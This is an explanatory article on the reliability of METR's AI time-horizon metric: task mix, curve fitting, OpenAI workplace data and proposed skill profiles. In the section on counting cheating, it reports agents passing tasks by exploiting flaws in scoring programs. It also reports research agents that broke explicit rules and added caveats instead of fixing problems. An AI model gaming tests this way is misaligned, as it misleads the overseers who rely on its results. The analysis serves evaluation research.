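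The new suite's effect on the measured growth rate depends on the period. From 2019 onwards, the doubling time was 196 days with either suite. The two results agree partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and reused their old horizons in the new trend. The new suite shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days for the period from 2023 onwards, and from 109 to 89 days for the period from 2024 onwards. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it says happens when a team updates a suite without rigid rules for selecting tasks.

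Time Horizon 1.1's doubling time since 2023 is within the confidence interval of the original estimate. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their results should agree more closely than results from two entirely different suites would.

The November 2026 update changed the mix again, adding tasks estimated to take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than Time Horizon 1.1's doubling time since 2023 and longer than its doubling time since 2024. These differences, each about 20 days, could easily come from the choice of tasks, models or starting year, so the figures can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed.

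### Too few long tasks

The strongest models pass most of the short tasks, so their horizons depend on the few long ones. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 unreliable. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and if a model passes most of them, its horizon is beyond the range of the data and METR can only estimate it by extending the fitted curve.

This makes it hard to interpret the rapid growth of early 2026. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical accident.

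When a suite has few long tasks, their mix is also likely to be accidental. If ten tasks fall in the range where a model starts to fail, replacing two of them changes the mix there by 20 percentage points. The human completion times for long tasks are another weakness. Time Horizon 1.1 has more than twice as many tasks of at least eight hours as the original suite, but the number timed from actual human attempts fell from six to five, so the increase depends on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take.

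Random errors in the estimated task lengths would barely affect the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. A consistent error that affected only long tasks would affect it more. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4o has a horizon of 5 minutes and Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, a difference of six doublings. If the long tasks took half as long as METR lists, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 160 minutes. The difference would then be five doublings, and the doubling time between these models would be a fifth longer. METR's note on misreadings of the horizon credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, with pointing out that such an error could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

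METR wrote the short, one-step questions mainly to measure early models, and without them the margins of error become very wide. The note acknowledges that these questions are of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software. It argues that this hardly affects the trend, since the growth rate is similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The original paper partly supports this. When METR left out the one-step questions, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025.

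Writing more long tasks is slow and expensive, and it may not be enough. If difficulty again rose little with length among the added tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian warn it might, a model's time horizon could quickly double several times. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem in the title of the November update, which describes model capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Different calculations from the same results

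Changing the tasks produces new results, but the horizon can also change when researchers apply a different statistical model of success to the same results. The changes METR described in March 2026 were to this statistical model, and they lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

In its March note, METR also tried a separate flexible curve for each model, but these predicted held-out results no better than straight lines with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve probably did better because all models share it, so it is fitted to every model's results. It moved some of the horizons in the 2-to-15-minute range outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

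Another modelling choice is how to treat the human times. METR's calculation takes each task's listed time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, instead carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons, which widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the listed times were all too long or all too short by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

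The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. We would expect this if most of the errors affected all tasks about equally. For example, doubling every human time doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. However, the analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, the listed times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and the growth rate would be wrong as well. The post has no named academic authors and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so it needs checking, but its results agree with METR's own view that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

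None of these calculations shows how performance would change on a different mix of tasks, because even a better curve would describe only software tasks.

### How to count cheating

The largest reported difference comes from how METR counts runs in which the model cheated, not from the tasks or the curve. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs. The largest figure is more than 23 times the smallest, and METR did not consider any of them robust.

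The way an evaluator scores cheating can change the time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts a four-hour task six times. It passes legitimately twice, fails twice and twice gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 33% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if the evaluator leaves them out and 67% if the evaluator accepts them as passes. If the agent had the same results on all four-hour tasks and its success curve had a slope of 0.6, its horizon would be about 1.8, 4 or 8.9 hours, respectively.

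Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent does the work as intended. This may underestimate its ability, because the agent might have succeeded honestly if the flaw had not existed. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the agent would have passed them as often as it passed the others. This overestimates its ability if it cheats mainly when the honest solution is difficult. If it cheats on every attempt at a task, the task drops out of the calculation, which changes the mix of tasks.

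Counting the cheating runs as passes measures how often the agent gets a passing score by any method. Finding a flaw in the test may take good planning and tool use, so this rule can credit the agent with real skills. But a program that passes only by exploiting that flaw is useless to someone who needs working software.

The differences for GPT-5.6 Sol are probably so large because they depend on results for the longest tasks. METR treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on this suite, and 71 and 270 hours are longer than any task in it. When a model passes nearly every task, reclassifying a few runs of the longest ones can greatly change where the fitted curve crosses 50%. The three figures therefore show that the scoring rule matters a lot for this model, but they don't show that it could honestly complete tasks lasting 270 hours.

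### Can a developer game the figure?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity and machine learning, the subjects of most of the 14 tasks that then mattered for the best models. The developer could generate similar problems or pay a specialist company to write them. The post notes that OpenAI had openly targeted these abilities for its Codex programming models, but it doesn't accuse any company of doing so to improve its METR result.

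If a model went from passing 7 of the 14 tasks to passing 9, its success rate in that range would rise from 50% to 64%. With a slope of 0.6, that would nearly double its horizon if these tasks alone determined it. METR fits the curve to all the tasks, so the actual effect would usually be smaller, but two changed results could still change the horizon more than many months of general improvement.

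In the opening example, a single time horizon could mislead people if training lengthened the model's programming horizon from 8 to 32 hours but left its desktop horizon at 30 minutes.

| Share of programming tasks | Pooled horizon before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.1 hours | 18.7 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 20% | 47 minutes | 51 minutes |

A developer that knew the suite was 80% programming could truthfully report that its model's horizon had more than tripled, and the model would be better at programming. But it would be a mistake to infer a similar gain in desktop work, or in the planning and error recovery that desktop work requires.

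METR's note on misreadings accepts much of this argument. It says that developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training exercise, and that they train models extensively on such exercises. To make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which the note calls hard. The note also says that METR mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in one or two years. This could favour the kinds of task developers are about to make progress on.

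METR has some protection against models memorising particular tasks. It keeps some tasks private and runs them only through providers that agree not to retain the data. It also chooses the harness on a separate development set. But neither measure stops a developer from training on many other cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, so the objection in *How to game the METR plot* holds to that extent.

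METR's better defence is about the trend; its author has said that the growth rate over several years was always the more important result, and that it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A developer might gain one or two doublings of the time horizon by training for a small part of the suite, but the trend since GPT-2 covers many more doublings and models from several companies. The July 2025 study also found fast growth in science and mathematics, where training for METR's cybersecurity tasks probably wouldn't help much.

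That evidence does less to rule out narrow training in general than it seems to, because developers also train heavily on mathematics and other work that programs can check. Similar growth in all these areas could reflect similar investment. A better test would compare a model's gains on the kinds of task its developer targeted with its gains on the kinds the developer ignored, using tasks that take humans equally long. If only the targeted tasks improved, the longer horizon would reflect how closely the training matched the suite's mix of tasks.

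## Which abilities does the number miss because the tasks do not call for them?

Reweighting a suite changes how much each task counts, but it cannot make the suite measure an ability that none of the tasks require. The same is nearly true of an ability they require only a little. Suppose that one of the skills in the earlier formula, where skills multiply, is judgment, the ability to choose well when no rule or test gives the answer. Two agents have judgment levels of 0 and 3. On tasks with a judgment difficulty of −5, poor judgment makes the first agent fail 0.7% of its attempts and the second almost none, so their pass rates hardly differ. On tasks with a difficulty of 2, the first agent's judgment is good enough 12% of the time and the second's 73%. If the agents were equal in everything else, a suite made up of the first kind of task would give them practically the same time horizon.

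METR's suite is closer to that kind than most paid work is, largely because a program has to score the results.

### What a scoring program can't check

A program can easily score the data-conversion task described earlier, because the task has one right output and comes with examples. Suppose instead a colleague asks an agent to clean up old sales records so the company can use them next year. The agent has to settle what "use" means, perhaps by asking the sales team, who may want something different from the accountants. It also has to decide which near-identical records are duplicates, and a bad decision may go unnoticed until a forecast goes wrong months later. The program it writes should also be easy for a colleague to read and change, which can't be checked by comparing output files.

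METR acknowledged most of these gaps in its 2025 paper, which lists systematic differences between the task suite and real work (quoted in Transformer). Automatic scoring restricts the form of a solution, so the tasks are less open-ended and need fewer value judgments. No task involves other agents that act on their own. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

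Because the tasks do not punish mistakes, they are a weak test of error recovery. Of the two agents described earlier, one made few errors and the other repaired many, and only irreversible steps distinguished their results. A test of planning also needs limited resources, because an agent with plenty of time and computing power can try things in any order and still finish.

The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most AI benchmarks, like METR's, use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Such tasks let researchers run the same test on models released years apart and compare the scores.

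### Messiness

METR rated its tasks for "messiness" to find out how much their tidiness matters. A task gets one point for each of 16 features that tend to make real work harder than test tasks. These features include mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change by themselves, scoring rules that the instructions don't spell out, no supplied way to check the work, and a need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

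METR then compared the success rate on each task with the rate expected from its length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. If models pass 50% of tasks with a messiness score of 3, they should pass about 34% of equally long tasks with a score of 5.

Messy tasks are therefore harder for models than their human times imply, but you can't tell from the rating which ability the models lack. Four points can come from any four features, so the total combines different demands, much as the time horizon combines different skills. The line also can't be extended to a research paper, because at 12 points the predicted success rate would be about 70 percentage points lower than on a task of average messiness, and so below zero for most long tasks.

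Success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. This is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the tasks being clean, although even the messier half is clean compared with writing a research paper.

### Judging the work as a whole

METR's *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025) compared automatic tests with human review of the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. Its code passed the project maintainers' own tests on 38% of them, but when people reviewed the code as a maintainer would, none of it was ready to add to the project. Code that did its main job often had too few tests, poor documentation or bad formatting. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed the tests, roughly a third of the time people took to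 do a whole task.

If METR had scored these tasks by review alone, the model would have had no 50% horizon on them at any length. That result would understate how useful the model is to someone who wants to save time, because 26 minutes of repairs is still much less than doing the job from scratch. It's unclear whether the model couldn't write good documentation or didn't realise that the maintainers would expect it. If it didn't realise, then it failed to work out what the goal was, and clearer instructions might fix that. The sample is small, and the model dates from early 2025, so newer models may have closed much of the gap.

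Human judges were similarly strict about a wider range of work that year. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a test in which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave agents freelance projects in product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing. Forty judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. They accepted 2.5% of the work by the best agent, Manus, and 0.8% of the work by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last. These figures are also too old to describe current models.

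AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more recent study, in which a team based at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers who had written the questions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

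The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both finished with over half of their budget for model calls unspent, although they could monitor their spending and had been encouraged to use the whole budget. Their own automated reviews raised many of the problems the experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of doing different research.

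Much of this is poor planning and error recovery, which METR's tasks also test. An agent that reads an error message and reruns a failing program has to notice a problem and try something else, as does an agent whose research direction is failing. But the research agent has to abandon several days' work because of a doubt, with no test to confirm that the new direction is better. Strong error recovery in programming may therefore be a poor guide to error recovery in research.

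Two papers are very little evidence for a general claim about research. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents broke explicit rules, including strict length limits, so some of their failures had nothing to do with how open the question was.

### METR's judgment tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment more directly. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

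By this account, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Press reports disagree about whether there were any exceptions, so the number may not have been zero. Even if it was, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many evaluations designed by people would have met the same standard. A design can also fail because the idea is dull, because the test is impractical, or because the model doesn't know what METR already has.

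Scoring arguments comes closer to measuring judgment alone, since it seems to need few tools and no long sequence of steps. A model that does it badly probably isn't failing because it typed a wrong command. But the model's scores are hard to mark, because philosophers often disagree about the quality of an argument.

Models may be weaker at such tasks because of how they are trained. The heavy training on checkable work mentioned earlier uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

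The abilities that METR's scoring programs can't test are therefore often the ones that developers can't easily train. These abilities are probably weaker than the ones METR measures, so a time horizon from automatically scored tasks is likely to overstate what a model can do in work that nobody can check quickly.

### Success rates at OpenAI

Researchers who use workplace data don't have to invent realistic tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

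| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied widely by kind of work. OpenAI gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and evaluated. For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

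Success rates for monitoring a training run and launching one differ by 44 percentage points, even though both jobs involve much the same system. That suggests the jobs depend on different abilities, but they may also differ in length. If a person typically takes ten minutes to check a run and half a day to launch one, length could explain much of the difference. Comparing monitoring and launching tasks of similar length would be more informative.

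Both the human times and the success rates are OpenAI's own estimates, based on tasks its staff chose to delegate, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which could move the figures in either direction. Suppose half of the delegated tasks are like monitoring a run and half are like writing serving code, with an overall success rate of 52%. If staff learn which tasks agents do well and raise the share of monitoring to 80%, the rate rises to about 68% without any improvement in the agents. If they instead give the agents harder work, the rate can stay flat while the agents improve.

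Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August. The data sort the agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. High-level planning remained rare. OpenAI's success rates are more realistic than METR's in many ways, but they also provide little evidence about high-level planning.

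The evidence on abilities the tasks do not call for comes mainly from asking people. OpenAI's staff told the company that models were still worse than the staff themselves at picking promising research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They attributed most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people, although one specialist in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was better than the models at knowing which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. TechRadar adds that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An automatic test would also miss some of those mistakes.

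### Do the charts mislead?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart overstates what agents do in practice. He also argues that the chart, and the forecasts that extend it, mislead about how fast AI is improving.

In his argument about current ability, he compares 80% horizons estimated from company data with ones estimated from benchmarks. From data published by the two companies, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some failures may come from ambiguous or unsolvable requests or from broken tools. For the benchmark estimates, he uses a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. This gives roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI,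 which are 41 and 33 times the estimates from company data.

These benchmark figures are extrapolated from another index. The highest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That horizon is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. The comparison is between different companies' models, but it shows how much of the 33-fold gap depends on the rule of thumb.

The two sides also measure human time differently. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same issues, and Naam notes that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold between generally skilled people and specialists. If OpenAI's times are for people who know its code well, a fair comparison would divide the 33-fold gap in Naam's headline comparison by roughly 5 to 18. That leaves a still large gap of about two to seven times for messiness, stricter standards and everything else.

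Naam's claim about growth would matter more if it were true. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, and so the gap between benchmark and workplace is widening. OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough check. If the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) represents the whole range, METR's formula can be fitted exactly to the two rates for each month.

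| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| Implied doubling time | 5 months | 19 months |

Agents' 50% time horizon grew only a little more slowly on OpenAI's own work than on METR's suite, where recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months. Their 80% horizon on OpenAI's work barely grew. Both results come from the same four percentages. The odds of success grew by a larger factor on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve of success against task length shallower and limited the growth of the 80% horizon.

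The 80% column is less reliable than the 50% column. It describes tasks of about 15 minutes, but the data used here start at two hours, so it depends entirely on the curve keeping its shape for shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that it doesn't on METR's suite, where 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute tasks. The 50% column needs much less extrapolation, but changes in what staff delegate could still distort it.

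A defender of the chart can reply that a benchmark can track progress without matching success rates at work. Suppose every workplace task were as hard for an agent as a benchmark task ten times as long. The workplace horizon would always be a tenth of METR's, and the two would double at the same time. The chart would overstate the length of workplace tasks an agent can do now, but it would correctly show how long that length takes to double.

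This defence works only if the ratio stays roughly constant. The similar growth on METR's messier and cleaner tasks supports that assumption, as does the 50% column above. The reinforcement learning argument counts against it, since developers can keep improving the skills a program can check while judgment lags behind. Naam's 80% figures would also count against it if they hold up. Seven months of data from one company, on tasks its staff selected, can't settle whether the ratio is constant. A better test would give successive models the same sample of past workplace tasks, have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and compare the models' progress with their time horizons on METR's suite.

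## How could a skill profile be reported beside the time horizon?

METR could publish separate scores for planning, error recovery and tool use next to each model's time horizon, but it couldn't get them just by reanalysing its existing pass/fail results. It would have to know how much of each skill each task demands, and have tasks whose demands don't all rise together.

### Why existing results aren't enough

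A multidimensional item response model gives each AI model several abilities instead of one. With one ability for each of the three skills, the formula is:

logit *p* = *a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ − *d*

Here *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and *θ*₃ are the AI model's planning, error recovery and tool use, and *d* is the task's difficulty. The weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ measure how much the task depends on each skill, and a weight of zero means that the skill makes no difference.

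Suppose longer tasks need more planning, more error recovery and more tool calls, always in the same proportion. The three weights might be 0.2 each on a short task and 1 each on a long one. Success then depends only on the sum of the three abilities, so a model with abilities of 3, 1 and 1 has the same chance on every task as a model with 1, 1 and 3. More runs or more tasks of the same sort won't separate them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same results.

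A partial overlap also makes the estimates less precise. If the planning and recovery weights have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, the margin of error on each ability is roughly 2.3 times as wide as it would be with uncorrelated weights. Offsetting this would take about five times as many tasks.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, ran into this problem with 19,535 benchmark questions. They began with 18 capabilities and had two language models rate how much of each a question demands. They dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed, then merged the other 16 into eight, because hard questions tended to demand many capabilities at once. The eight include planning, which 94% of the questions require, but not error recovery. Even after the merging, the questions didn't fully separate planning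 from the other capabilities, so a higher planning score with a lower score elsewhere would have fitted the answers nearly as well.

HORIZON, the benchmark of deliberately lengthened tasks, has the same problem. Wang and colleagues define a task's length and its number of nested decisions separately, but they lengthen tasks by adding decisions, so their results can't show whether the length or the number of nested decisions made agents fail.

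### Rating what each task demands

The first remedy is to rate every task for each skill before looking at any model's results. Zhou and colleagues' scales from 0 to 5, which describe each level in words and give examples, could serve as a template. A scale for error recovery might put a task at 1 if mistakes produce a message that explains the fix, at 3 if mistakes produce no message but the task supplies examples to check against, and at 5 if the agent has to invent its own check after hours of work. METR has already rated its tasks for 16 features of messiness, including irreversible mistakes, and could use those features separately instead of adding them up.

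Ratings of a task predict agents' success better when they draw on more than the instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, had a language model rate coding tasks on qualities such as how easy the work is to verify and how much specialist knowledge it takes. They used the ratings to predict which agents would pass tasks that weren't used to fit the method. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, predictions using ratings of the instructions alone ranked a random success above a random failure 79% of the time. This rose to 85% when the rater was also given the existing code, the tests and a correct solution.

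Ratings also contain mistakes. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list the skills that each of 9,523 questions requires, and grouped the answers into 100 skills. Three engineers checked 780 of the question-skill pairings and accepted 84% of them. The share would probably be lower for long agentic tasks, because a task can often be done in several ways that require different skills.

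Good ratings still don't solve the identification problem. If every long task rates high on everything, the ratings only document the overlap.

### Tasks of equal length that differ in one demand

Removing the overlap requires tasks designed for that purpose. Ge and colleagues suggest using tasks that differ in a single aspect to find out what causes difficulty. The 56-minute data-conversion task could have two versions. In the low-recovery version, the examples include dates such as 23/05/2021, so an agent will probably get the date rule right at once. In the high-recovery version, the first few examples suggest the wrong rule, and the agent can discover the mistake only by comparing them with later ones.

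People would also take longer on the second version, so the designers would have to trim it elsewhere, perhaps by removing a column, until both versions took about 56 minutes. The match would then be slightly imperfect, because the trimmed version would require a little less of something else. It is also hard to verify that the times match, because individual times vary so much that with four attempts at each version, the measured ratio between the two could be wrong by a factor of three. Averaging over 20 such pairs reduces the error to about 30%.

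A small design would cross two lengths with two levels of recovery demand. The results below are invented.

| Human time | Recovery demand | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Low | 90% | 75% |
| 1 hour | High | 50% | 65% |
| 4 hours | Low | 65% | 45% |
| 4 hours | High | 15% | 35% |

Models X and Y both pass 70% of the one-hour tasks and 40% of the four-hour tasks, so METR's formula gives each a 50% time horizon of about 2.6 hours. Their 80% horizons are also equal. When the horizon is calculated separately for tasks with low and high recovery demand, X's is 6.9 hours on the low-demand tasks and 1 hour on the high-demand tasks, while Y's is 3.2 hours and 2 hours. At both task lengths, high recovery demand divides X's odds of success by about 10 and Y's by about 1.6.

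The number of tasks matters more here than the number of runs, because repeated runs of a task usually give the same result. With 20 tasks in each of the four cells, the margin of error on the difference between the two models' losses is about 28 percentage points. X loses 45 points on average and Y loses 10, so their 35-point gap would be detectable. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 150 tasks per cell, or 600 in all, compared with 228 in METR's whole suite. Crossing all three skills with two lengths makes 16 cells, which would take 320 tasks at 20 per cell.

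### Fitting the model and checking it

METR's results cover 26 models and 228 tasks. If each task had a free difficulty and three free weights, there would be 912 numbers to estimate for the tasks alone. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks have few test-takers and many items, the reverse of most human testing, and that a standard estimation method may not suit them. Fixing the weights in advance from the ratings avoids having to estimate most of those numbers.

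Fixing the skills beforehand also gives the dimensions a meaning. Arda and colleagues compared their method with one that finds its own dimensions, and trained each repeatedly on results from 3,811 language models. The dimensions found by the second method were unrelated from one training run to the next, and even after the best possible realignment their correlations averaged only 0.10 to 0.43. With the skills fixed beforehand, the average was 0.96. But a stable score can still have the wrong label. If the raters confused planning with background knowledge, every run would repeat the mistake.

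The formula above lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. Prunty and colleagues use an alternative that can lean towards the weakest skill. For each skill, they subtract the task's demand from the model's ability to get a margin *m*. For two skills, the version they settled on is:

logit *p* = *α* − ln(½(e^−*m*₁ + e^−*m*₂))

The constant *α* sets the overall level. If *α* = 0 and a model exceeds the planning demand by 2 but falls short of the recovery demand by 1, this formula gives it a 41% chance of success. Averaging the two margins would give 62%, and counting only the weaker skill would give 27%.

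Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents to test whether their method could recover a known profile. When they fitted a separate *α* for each agent, the estimated pattern of strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.92 with the true pattern, but the overall level correlated at only 0.12. Sharing one *α* across all agents raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98. A profile fitted to a single model would therefore give the model's relative strengths and weaknesses but not its overall level, which is one practical reason to print the profile next to a time horizon. The simulation can't show that real tasks follow the formula, because the same formula produced the simulated answers.

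The last step is to hide some tasks, predict the results on them and compare the profile's errors with those of a single-ability version. The comparison is fair only if both versions use the ratings to predict how hard the hidden tasks are. Otherwise the profile might predict better just because it was given more information about the tasks. The hidden tasks should also come in whole families, as they did when Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves, so that one crossword task can't help to predict another.

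Testing predictions on held-out data is a safer way to choose the number of skills than relying on a formula that penalises extra ones. Huang and colleagues chose their two-skill model of planning questions partly because it had the best BIC, a score that penalises every extra estimated number, more heavily in larger samples. Their published BIC values match a sample size of nine, although there were 1,040 questions. With a sample size of ten or more, BIC would have favoured one skill. Their held-out results don't depend on BIC, but the gain from a second skill was modest, with accuracy rising from 84.7% to 86.1%. Versions with three and four skills predicted slightly better. Huang and colleagues held out individual answers, not whole questions, so they didn't test prediction on new tasks.

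No published study seems to have carried out all these steps for planning, error recovery and tool use on tasks with human times.

### Simpler reports

Some less ambitious reports need no new statistical model.

| Report | Tasks | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons by kind of task | Dozens of each kind, at several lengths | No extra | One |
| Success at fixed human times | Dozens near each length | No extra | One |
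| 50% and 80% horizons together | More tasks near the 80% point | No extra | One |
| Success with errors introduced | Existing tasks plus a faulty copy of each | At least double | One |
| Full profile | Hundreds, with demands that vary separately | No extra | Dozens, or fewer if ratings fix the skills |

METR's July 2025 comparison of domains reported horizons by kind of task. Doing the same within the software suite would require pooling its 79 families into a few larger groups, since the average family has only three tasks. METR says in its note on misreadings that there is too little data for some analyses of subsets. Even with enough tasks, a short horizon on cybersecurity wouldn't show whether the model had trouble with planning or with tool use.

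Nguyen and Fithian chart success at seven fixed human times, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, which is more useful than a single horizon to someone whose tasks all take about an hour. Their method calculates all seven percentages from a single ability value for each AI model, so two models with the same success rate at one hour must have the same rate at every other length, even though the chart looks like a profile. Raw success rates within each range of lengths wouldn't have this restriction, but they would be noisier.

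METR already publishes 50% and 80% horizons together, which is useful to someone who needs reliability, but both come from one fitted curve. METR's note calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

Introducing errors comes closest to measuring a skill directly. *UndoBench* (2026), which has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, pairs every run that has a fault with a fault-free run that starts from the same random seed. The recovery score counts only the pairs in which the agent succeeded without the fault. If an agent passes 60 of 100 clean runs and 45 of those 60 when the fault is present, its recovery score is 75%. This removes much of the overlap with general competence that distorted the recovery rates in Wang and Li's robot study. It also creates a smaller problem, because a stronger agent passes harder clean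 runs and is therefore tested for recovery on harder tasks. Comparing two agents only on tasks that both pass cleanly would fix that. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses similar pairs to study the effect of a wrong but validly formatted instruction to a tool.

The same fault can test two agents differently. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that one agent's later tool calls may reveal the truth in time, while another's reveal it too late or never. The second agent had less chance to recover, whatever its skill. The wording of the error message also affects recovery. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test in which average success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1% when the message included a note on what had gone wrong and which tools could help. A recovery score should therefore come with a description of the harness.

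These tests also need many runs. Gupta (2026) planned 1,944 runs in *AgentFaultBench* to test whether recovery advice helps agents after a tool fails, but missing outcomes left two of the three comparisons inconclusive. Two of the stronger models completed all the recoverable cases, so those cases could not be used to rank them against each other.

### The case for one number

A time horizon can be explained in one sentence, which is partly why METR chose its method. A skill profile needs a definition for every skill, and readers will disagree with some of those definitions. Planning, for example, may be more than one skill. Huang and colleagues' two abilities were both kinds of planning: working out what an action would do next, and working out which situations are reachable at all.

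A single score is also less noisy. If METR divided its tasks equally among three skills, each skill's score would have a margin of error about 1.7 times as wide as the whole suite's, and the difference between two skill scores would be even less certain. When skills correlate strongly, the overall score can be a better guide to a particular skill than that skill's own test. Suppose a short planning test has a reliability of 0.6 and the whole suite has a reliability of 0.9. Scores on the planning test will then correlate at 0.77 with true planning ability. If true planning ability correlates at 0.9 with overall ability, scores on the whole suite will correlate at 0.85 with true planning ability, so the suite is the better measure of planning. If planning and overall ability correlate at only 0.7, the suite's figure drops to 0.66 and the planning test is worth reporting.

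A single time horizon is also easier to track over years. Separate skill tests would reach their ceilings at different times, as Gupta's has for some models, and replacing them one by one would break up the trends. A profile would add little to the long-run growth rate, which METR's note treats as the main result. Separate scores would also give developers separate targets. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-by-step signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may be based on the same mistaken idea of progress.

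Within coding, a single ability score for each model predicts success well. Ge and colleagues gave each language model one number and each harness another, and added the two. For combinations they hadn't seen on SWE-bench Verified, this method ranked a random success above a random failure 93% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from knowing which tasks are hard, since using only each task's average pass rate gave 85%. Adding the two numbers also keeps models in the same order under every harness, whereas Ding and colleagues saw the order change. Ge and colleagues expect the method to work less well as companies train models for particular harnesses.

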